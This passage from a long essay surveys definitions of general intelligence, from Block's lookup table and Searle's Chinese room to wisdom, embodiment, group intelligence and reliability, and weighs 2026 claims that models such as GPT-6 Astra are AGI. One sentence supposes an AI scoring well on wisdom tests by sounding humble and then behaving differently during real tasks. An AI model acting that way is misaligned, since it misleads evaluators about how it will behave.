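These definitions leave out how a system produces its results, so even an enormous table of stored answers could qualify. This matters in practice when the work changes. A new employee learns within weeks which customers pay late, and can move to a job that didn't exist when she left school. A system may do every task as it is done today and still be unable to learn on the job or take up a new one. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the required tasks, and Nilsson also wanted systems to be able to learn,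 but the charter's wording doesn't include it.

Economic definitions also miss work that nobody pays for. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people in 64 countries spend about 16 billion hours a day on unpaid care, the equivalent of two billion full-time jobs. A nanny who calms a frightened child is doing economically valuable work, but the same work has no price when the child's father does it. Statisticians can estimate a price from the nanny's wages, but the estimate covers only the part of a parent's work that someone else could do for money.

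Physical work is the largest deliberate omission. Nilsson's test and Grace's "every task" both include it, but Morris and colleagues do not require it. A system could therefore reach the highest level of general intelligence on their scale even if no machine could change a dressing or mend a boiler.

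## Which capacities do nearly all the definitions leave out?

A machine that only looked up stored answers could meet most of the definitions covered so far, but few people would call it intelligent. People disagree about whether intelligence requires consciousness, a body or good judgement about goals, whether a team can have it, and how reliable it has to be. Most definitions settle few of these questions.

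### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block explains how programmers could build his imaginary table for a typed conversation lasting an hour. They write one sensible reply to every sentence a judge could open with, then one to everything the judge could type next, and so on until the replies cover the full hour. The machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and types the stored reply. It would pass any test of the planned length, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

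He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until you learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Definitions based on results can't distinguish Jones from a real master, but Chollet's can, because a table that contains the whole solution before it starts gets no credit for learning.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block estimates that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Shieber (2014) calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* how long a conversation such a table could cover under the laws of physics. Speech carries about 17 bits a second, so each extra second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. A memory the size of the universe, packed far more densely than any real device, would run out after 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times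 wider would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross such a large memory reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition is a claim about a concept. This reply works against anyone who thinks intelligence is the ability to give sensible answers. It is weaker against a definition of Carnap's type, which only has to be useful in the actual world. Block also considers that defence, and answers that nobody had given any reason to expect a purely behavioural definition to be useful to science.

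A definition could also exclude the table by requiring efficiency, so that a system's resources can't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that anyone who adds this requirement accepts his main claim, that intelligence depends on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the requirement is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, a smaller table with a few conversational tricks might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, because nobody knows whether the brain avoids it.

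*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) builds efficiency into its definition by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of the system's full description. A table of 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A short program for multiplication scores far higher, because the same few rules produce any number of answers. Oddly, the definition also implies that a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers perfectly doesn't "know" addition, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit.

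In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) doubts that the table must be unintelligent. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, they could automatically convert it into a table of all its replies. McDermott sees the table as an optimised version of the program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. But the program would have done the thinking while filling in the table, so Block could answer that the table echoes the program just as Jones echoes the grandmasters.

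For machines that could exist, a long and varied conversation is much better evidence than Block's example suggests. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out the argument that a compact program could manage such a conversation only if it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason. The practical worry is that a language model can memorise the answers to a particular benchmark, even though it can't store every possible conversation. Researchers could check for this by looking inside the model, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all the evidence about machine cognition comes from behaviour.

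### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows only English sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese through a slot and follows the book to send out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and that running the right program is therefore not enough for understanding.

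The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room is that the whole system understands even though the person doesn't, just as no single brain cell understands English. Choi instead asks what the book must contain. A questioner can ask for the sum of any two numbers, so a finite book can't list all the answers and must include a method for working them out. Choi concludes that the book contains knowledge, at least in subjects where answers can be right or wrong. This makes the room much less like a mindless list, but it doesn't refute Searle, who could accept that the book gets every sum right and still deny that anything in the room grasps what a number is. It is hard to say what that grasp would add, though, since the answers would be the same without it.

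Most definitions count understanding to the extent that it affects performance. Gottfredson's, for example, includes understanding complex ideas, and the tests measure this by people's answers. Morris and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Choi all deliberately exclude consciousness (there being something it feels like to be the system).

In people, intelligence and consciousness occur together, which is some reason to think they are connected. But people also solve problems unconsciously, as when an answer comes to them in the shower. Including consciousness would also make the definition nearly impossible to apply. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) points out that outside researchers can't closely inspect the newest models, and that findings about last year's open models may not apply to them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) keeps the two concepts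 apart because a being with both would raise the most serious ethical questions, and we can't ask whether a machine has both if one word covers them.

### Judging goals

Tests usually supply a goal. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) discusses problems that don't come with one. Some involve values that don't fit on a single scale, such as money and affection between siblings. In others, the choice changes what the person making it will want afterwards. Still others are so unfamiliar that nobody can list the possible outcomes.

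Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a set of strategies for handling such problems. Some are simple rules, such as putting family relationships first. Others are metacognitive: recognising what you don't know, looking for other viewpoints, and deciding which rule suits the situation. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. The cardiologist's expertise would not be enough for this, because she also has to recognise its limits.

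According to Johnson and colleagues, working out what goals to give an AI is itself a problem of this type. In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) argues that a system isn't generally intelligent unless it can re-examine both its picture of the world and the goals it was given. Otherwise, more intelligence may only make it more efficient at pursuing a foolish goal. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can agree that such a system is dangerous and still reject the definition, because calling the system unintelligent would make it sound less dangerous than it is.

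Success at re-examining goals is also hard to define. A system that rejects a terrible goal and one that rejects a good goal have both re-examined what they were told. To mark one right and the other wrong, a test would need a standard for judging values, and people don't agree on one. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems new and detailed dilemmas and having people score the reasoning rather than the conclusion. This avoids the need for an agreed standard of values, but a system could score well by sounding humble and then behave quite differently when carrying out a task. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace experience of a system in the real world.

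Metacognition is easier to measure than wisdom, because researchers can compare a system's confidence with its results. Johnson and colleagues thought the models of 2024 and early 2025 were particularly weak here, since they often invented answers instead of admitting ignorance. Google DeepMind's framework does include metacognition.

### A body

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the body as equipment that carries out the mind's instructions, but supporters of embodied cognition think moving and sensing are part of how animals think. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* gives the example of a crow hiding food from other crows. If it has been hiding food among leaves in a forest, it needs a new method on a riverbank, where it has only the bank and some straw. The paper calls this kind of adaptation "re-concretisation", fitting an abstract idea to a new situation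 through direct physical experience. It argues that AI models can't do this well because they learn from fixed data.

One piece of evidence is an image classifier that sometimes misjudged whether a photo showed an animal because it relied on blur. The classifier had learned a shortcut, but a robot with a camera could learn the same one. The paper also used the ARC puzzles to illustrate the advantage of having a body. Since then, a language model without a body has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted harness. Defenders of the theory could reply that the model did act in those games and see the results. That version of the theory is more plausible, but it requires only action and feedback, which an agent can get from a computer.

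People with paralysis pose a problem for the stronger version. Block notes that they keep the capacity to act intelligently even though they can't use it. But most of them could move when they were young, so their case doesn't show that intelligence can develop without movement. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, provide better evidence. Some of them never crawl or walk, yet they generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests. They can still see, hear, touch and talk to people, though, so a mind with no body at all remains untested.

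The claim that thinking depends on having a body is about how a system gets its abilities. A definition based only on results can't include that claim, even if it adds physical tasks.

### Teams

In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a general factor among groups instead of individuals. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving puzzles and making moral judgements together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the largest factor explained 43% of the variance. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking.

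Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. In 2016, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no single factor in groups that worked together online. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. A 2021 analysis of 22 studies, by a team that included Woolley, supported the group factor. Groups probably do differ in general ability, but it is unclear how much of a group's ability exceeds the sum of its members' abilities.

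AI makes the question more pressing. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents worked the whole time, that is about a century of work for one agent. We could credit the model the agents ran on, the whole team, or the harness that divided the work and passed results between agents.

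The team's success doesn't show that one agent could have done the same, just as an aircraft manufacturer's ability to design an airliner doesn't show that each employee could design one. It also doesn't show that the harness was responsible for the hardest part of the work. Researchers could find out more by running the same harness with a weaker model, and the original model alone with a century's worth of computing time. If the weaker team failed and the lone agent succeeded, the original team's success would be mostly due to the model.

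Definitions don't help much with this choice. Legg and Hutter's formula can treat the team as a single agent, but it has no rule for dividing the credit. Klotz argues that calling something intelligent is a judgement about how it behaves in a particular situation, not about a property it always has. On that view, the team can be intelligent at mathematics even if no further fact settles which part of it is intelligent. This suits the Navier–Stokes case but is less useful for predicting what the same model will do in a different harness.

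### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether models that can solve very hard problems can also be trusted with easy ones. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variations on one task. Models answered every question six times without tools.

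The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four questions right, with four tries at each question. By this measure, the same models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on whole families.

An average hides this because it doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose three models each get 3% of answers wrong on an exam with 100 families of four questions:

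| How the mistakes fall | Average | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on every question in three families | 97% | 97% |
| Always wrong on one question in each of 12 families | 97% | 88% |
| Wrong at random, 3% of the time | 97% | 61% |

You could learn to avoid the first model's weakness, but the third could fail at anything. This matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with nobody to correct it, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

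Across the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can fix many occasional mistakes but not the consistent ones. Using different models may not help either, because they often fail on the same question. On one variation of a spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes.

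It would also help if models could detect when their answers were likely to be wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show which models are best at detecting their own likely errors.

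These results don't show that people are more reliable than models. People got 90.8% on a single try, below the best models, and nobody tested them repeatedly. If their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 answers right only about one time in five. The choice of questions also affected both people's and models' scores, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and only question families in which at least three out of four people had solved the original.

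People and models did have difficulty with different things. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people were most accurate on visual questions. Supporters of embodied cognition might take this as evidence for their view, although better training on images could also close the gap.

We would think differently of a brilliant mathematician who sometimes couldn't count mugs, which suggests that reliability is part of intelligence. You could object that brilliant mathematicians make careless slips too, and that the best models rarely lacked the ability altogether, since they solved at least one question in every family. But a mathematician can usually find a slip when someone points it out. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure lowers a system's generality for failing easy problems. Legg and Hutter's formula uses expected reward, which is an average,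 so it would give all three models in the example the same score if each right answer earned the same reward.

### What each definition counts

In the table below, "excluded" means that the capacity was left out on purpose. "Not expressible" means that the definition as it stands has no way to count it, and "partly" means that the definition counts some of it. The groups column covers ability beyond that of the individual members, which only the psychologists' method is designed to isolate. Outcome prediction is marked "partly" for reliability because the logarithmic score heavily penalises confident mistakes. OpenAI's charter is marked "partly" for judging goals because managers and judges are paid to do this.

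| Definition | Right inner process | Consciousness | Judging goals | A body | Groups | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g and CHC theory | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Partly | Counted | Not expressible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Excluded | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Not expressible | Not expressible | Partly | Partly | Not expressible | Not expressible |
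| Universal intelligence | Excluded | Excluded | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Accurate world model | Counted | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Outcome prediction | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Partly |
| Prediction and steering | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
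| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Partly | Not expressible | Excluded | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| OpenAI's charter | Not expressible | Not expressible | Partly | Partly | Not expressible | Partly |
| Levels of AGI | Excluded | Excluded | Partly | Excluded | Not expressible | Partly |

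## By which definitions are the AI models of 2026 generally intelligent?

In February 2026 four researchers argued in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. (Eddy Chen is not the Chen who proposed the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.) In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chip maker Nvidia said much the same.

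### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Chen and colleagues start from the common definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They then remove requirements that we don't apply to people, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. A generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every field, think as people do or surpass them.

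They also want to judge machines by the evidence we use for people, which is what someone says and does. They sort this evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

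They judged that the leading models had reached the second tier, which is more than we expect of most people. AI has since produced results that arguably belong in the third tier, including the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out an inconsistency in Eddy Chen and colleagues' argument. They define general intelligence by what people can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans. A brain in a vat might be intelligent and still fail their definition. They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that don't need a body, as Morris and colleagues do.

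Tim Maudlin objected to treating people and machines alike. You can normally tell from a quick look that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He argued that what we know about how engineers built a model should likewise affect what we conclude from its answers. This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation. It is a weaker reason to distrust a new mathematical proof, because a computer can check the proof and an imitation would fail. But when another commenter asked whether any level of performance could persuade him, Maudlin said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output.

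Elisa Freschi objected that children learn a language from far less data than models need. Eddy Chen and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but they and Chollet disagree about whether it is true of intelligence.

*Nature* also published a reply, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version of it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high benchmark scores don't show real-world flexibility, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

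They also accuse Eddy Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they take to be flexible competence in new situations. That history is doubtful. They treat economic definitions as a later reinterpretation, but Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was about replacing human minds in industrial and military work. Some of their evidence is also already outdated. They played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems because the methods mostly recombined existing techniques and the problems were sometimes obscure, which the Navier–Stokes problem is not.

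### What people claimed in September

At the press briefing for Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether the model qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

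Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that his company sold OpenAI the chips it used to train Astra. OpenAI's own account didn't use the term, and on the same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

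Huang gave no definition. The Next Web reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter and describes it as systems generally smarter than humans, but the charter's wording is about economically valuable work. Brockman came closest to his own definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said the real question was whether a system behaves as you would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for memory storage because of that difference. Brockman also said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, without claiming to know which.

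Agüera y Arcas puts the date years earlier. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still do mathematics or compose music. In a language model, he argues, language and reasoning can't be separated cleanly, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of others. His claim is only about generality, not how well the system does those tasks.

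### Replies from researchers

On September 10 the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests proposed for general intelligence over the years. It lists Astra's results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 57.9% on a test of work in a command-line terminal. But many of the proposed tests had no results for Astra. For Turing's game, the only results it could cite were for earlier GPT models. Some of the older tests need a robot, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

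The comparison also shows why one system's achievements shouldn't be credited to another. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. AI can now make major mathematical discoveries, but this proof doesn't show that Astra can.

Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games didn't persuade Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher. He told ACS, a professional body for computing, that the games measure only one part of intelligence. He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

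Joscha Bach, who helped to popularise the term AGI, objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Chollet also emphasises efficiency, but Bach's standard is much higher, since no person meets it either. Goertzel had tried Astra and found that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing only what Goertzel can do is an odd objection to human-level intelligence, since matching an accomplished researcher on everything he asks would be a strong result. The lack of a creative spark is a more serious objection, but he offered no test for it.

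### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree on a test. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts.
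4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

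For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must work with little or no human help. Using ten completely separate systems isn't allowed, but some tailoring is, with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in a strange kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. Both agreed that success would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does, so the odds favour Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning.

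When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that a few days later he conceded that Astra met one or two. A panel of judges will decide which tasks have been met. The evidence is strongest for the tasks closest to games and mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution is a reasonable candidate for the ninth task, and AI systems can already turn at least some difficult proofs into checkable form. But the tenth task requires success on all 20 papers from different areas, and the ARC games are much simpler than most video games.

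Four of the tasks are ones that Marcus and Brundage expect of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most talented people can do. To pass, a system therefore has to do at least two from the last group, so nearly every human would fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The test is still useful as a sufficient condition, because few people would deny that a system with eight of these abilities was general, but failing it would be much weaker evidence that a system was not.

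### Definition by definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest public language-model agents of late 2026. "Not decidable" means the definition has no threshold or nobody could apply it as it stands.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| g | Not decidable | A single system has no g |
| Gignac and Szodorai's AGI | Met | Models' scores on different tests correlate positively |
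| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Not tested | The published scores stop at GPT-5, with 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Not tested | The framework profiles only hypothetical systems |
| Universal intelligence | Not decidable | Nobody can calculate the score, and no score marks human level |
| Accurate world model | Not decidable | The definition doesn't specify what the model must be accurate about |
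| Outcome prediction | Met for public events | The best bots roughly tie with professionals, but tournaments omit everyday predictions |
| Prediction and steering | Not decidable | Agents do both in many domains, but there is no threshold |
| ARC Prize's AGI | Not tested | A full score covers short games, not every skill a person can learn |
| Turing's game | Met | Questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
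| Eddy Chen and colleagues' definition | Met | Models do expert-level work in many fields |
| OpenAI's charter | Not decidable | The charter doesn't specify which work counts or how to value it |
| Grace's "every task" | Not met | It includes all physical work, and machines must also be cheaper |
| Levels of AGI | Level 1 met; Level 2 not tested | There is no benchmark for "most cognitive tasks" |
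| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not tested | The judges have not ruled |

The AI models of 2026 clearly fail only one definition. The definitions they meet require conversation, correlated test scores, forecasts of public events or expert work on set tasks, and none requires a system to learn a job over several months. Most of the other definitions give no verdict, either because nobody has run the test or because the definition sets no standard.

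Some verdicts change with the evidence. When Aguilera Briones concluded that AI models did not meet the definition based on learning new skills, the best competition entry had solved only 24% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles. After the 2026 results, the remaining doubt is whether success at those games carries over to other skills. Researchers could find out by testing models on other skills, whereas no test can settle whether a model meets a definition without a threshold.

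### Why the facts don't settle it

Two people can agree about everything in the table and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. This happened in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, critics largely accepted the team's description of what the model did, but did not accept that this behavior counted as general intelligence.

He explains this with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts "essentially contested". Competent speakers argue endlessly about how to apply words such as "art" and "democracy" because these words both describe something and praise it. An argument about whether a government is a democracy is therefore partly about what is worth valuing in a government. "Intelligence" is similar, so someone who admires quick learning and someone who admires finished work will disagree about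 Astra no matter how many times it is tested. Aguilera Briones predicts that better evidence about what AI can do won't end the argument by itself.

He doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rivals recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about. Human beings are the obvious example, and Eddy Chen and colleagues treat them as one, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that people have general intelligence. Disputes over words can also end by agreement. Astronomers argued about whether Pluto was a planet until they voted on a definition in 2006, and although some still object, textbooks now list eight planets. AI researchers could vote too, but investors and governments would have more reason to ignore the result than they had with Pluto.

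Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it. A definition isn't false just because a company wrote it. But Huang's declaration would do badly on all four questions, because he offered no definition for anyone to certify or change, and his company sells the chips.

However, part of the disagreement is factual. Marcus expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and a year of records from ordinary workplaces would show whether he was right.

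### Relative to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" isn't even a complete statement. It has to specify four things: the set of possible tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing, memory, time and practice the system may use. With those fixed, a system's generality is its average score,

G = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ)

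where μ(τ) is the share of the time that task τ comes up and Π(τ) is the system's expected score on it, within the resource limits.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of written tasks and 20% of tasks that involve watching video. In an office where 90% of the tasks are written and the rest involve video, its average is 87.5%. In an office where half are written, its average is 57.5%. If the threshold for AGI is 80%, the agent qualifies only in the first office. Majumdar applies the same reasoning to people, so he considers "human-level" a comparison with a particular group rather than a measure of generality.

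His other results depend more heavily on their assumptions. One is that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI, because there may be a "cliff", a set of tasks on which its performance collapses. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If 1% of the tasks change and scores run from 0 to 1, the average can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system that close to the threshold is at risk. If every task changes slightly, the average could fall much further. Kelly and colleagues found something like this on a small scale, when models that solved one version of an easy question failed a close variation.

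Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. The proof resembles the proof that no program can tell in every case whether another program will finish. The result rules out a perfect automatic certificate, including one that an AI issues to itself, but still allows ordinary testing. If examiners draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed mix, they can estimate a system's success rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence.

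It is hard to deny that "general intelligence" is relative to a standard, but so are many useful words. Whether someone is fit depends on whether they want to climb stairs or run marathons, and doctors still find the word useful because the context usually makes the standard clear. The claim "AGI has arrived" lacks that context, so readers can't tell which standard is meant.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in defence of the term. He argues that a destination with vague boundaries can still give a meaningful direction, just as a driver who can't say exactly where London begins still knows whether she is getting closer. This argument worked well when AI systems were far from meeting any definition, and it still explains why nearly everyone agrees that Astra is closer to AGI than GPT-4 was. It helps less when systems are near the boundary. The definitions can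 also disagree about what counts as progress. Adding a million worked examples to a model's training data may improve its performance at work while lowering its score on Chollet's measure, which divides by experience and built-in knowledge.

### Should people stop using the term?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think the vagueness is useful to the people who sell AI. They argue that definitions mostly suit the interests of those who offer them, and that promises of AGI have helped to justify huge investments and a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up. They also treated autonomous science by AI as part of the myth. Later events have counted against that claim, but their objection to how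 people use the term doesn't depend on it, because companies can advertise a powerful technology misleadingly.

In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues gave reasons for researchers in particular to drop AGI as a goal. They argue that the shared term makes the field appear to have a shared aim when it doesn't, and lets people put off deciding what a system is for. They prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and from the people the technology affects. A hospital that wants fewer missed diagnoses, for example, can state that goal and measure progress towards it without mentioning general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) takes a similar view of the argument in *Nature*, finding the question behind it more troublesome than the answer.

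There are also good reasons to keep the term. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines, and the name AGI helped unite the few who wanted to try. The term still distinguishes a chess engine from a system that can draft a contract, write a program and plan a journey. A list of specific goals would miss some consequences of that difference, because people can use a general system for good or bad purposes that nobody listed. Any replacement would probably become just as vague once companies began to advertise with it. "Superintelligence" already shows signs of this, since Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

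Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have the stronger argument when someone is setting a research target or writing a contract, because both need a standard that people can check. In conversation, the word does little harm as long as the speaker can answer a follow-up question. Brockman's claim would be easy to assess if he had said which tasks he meant, whom Astra had to beat and whether it could use its notes.
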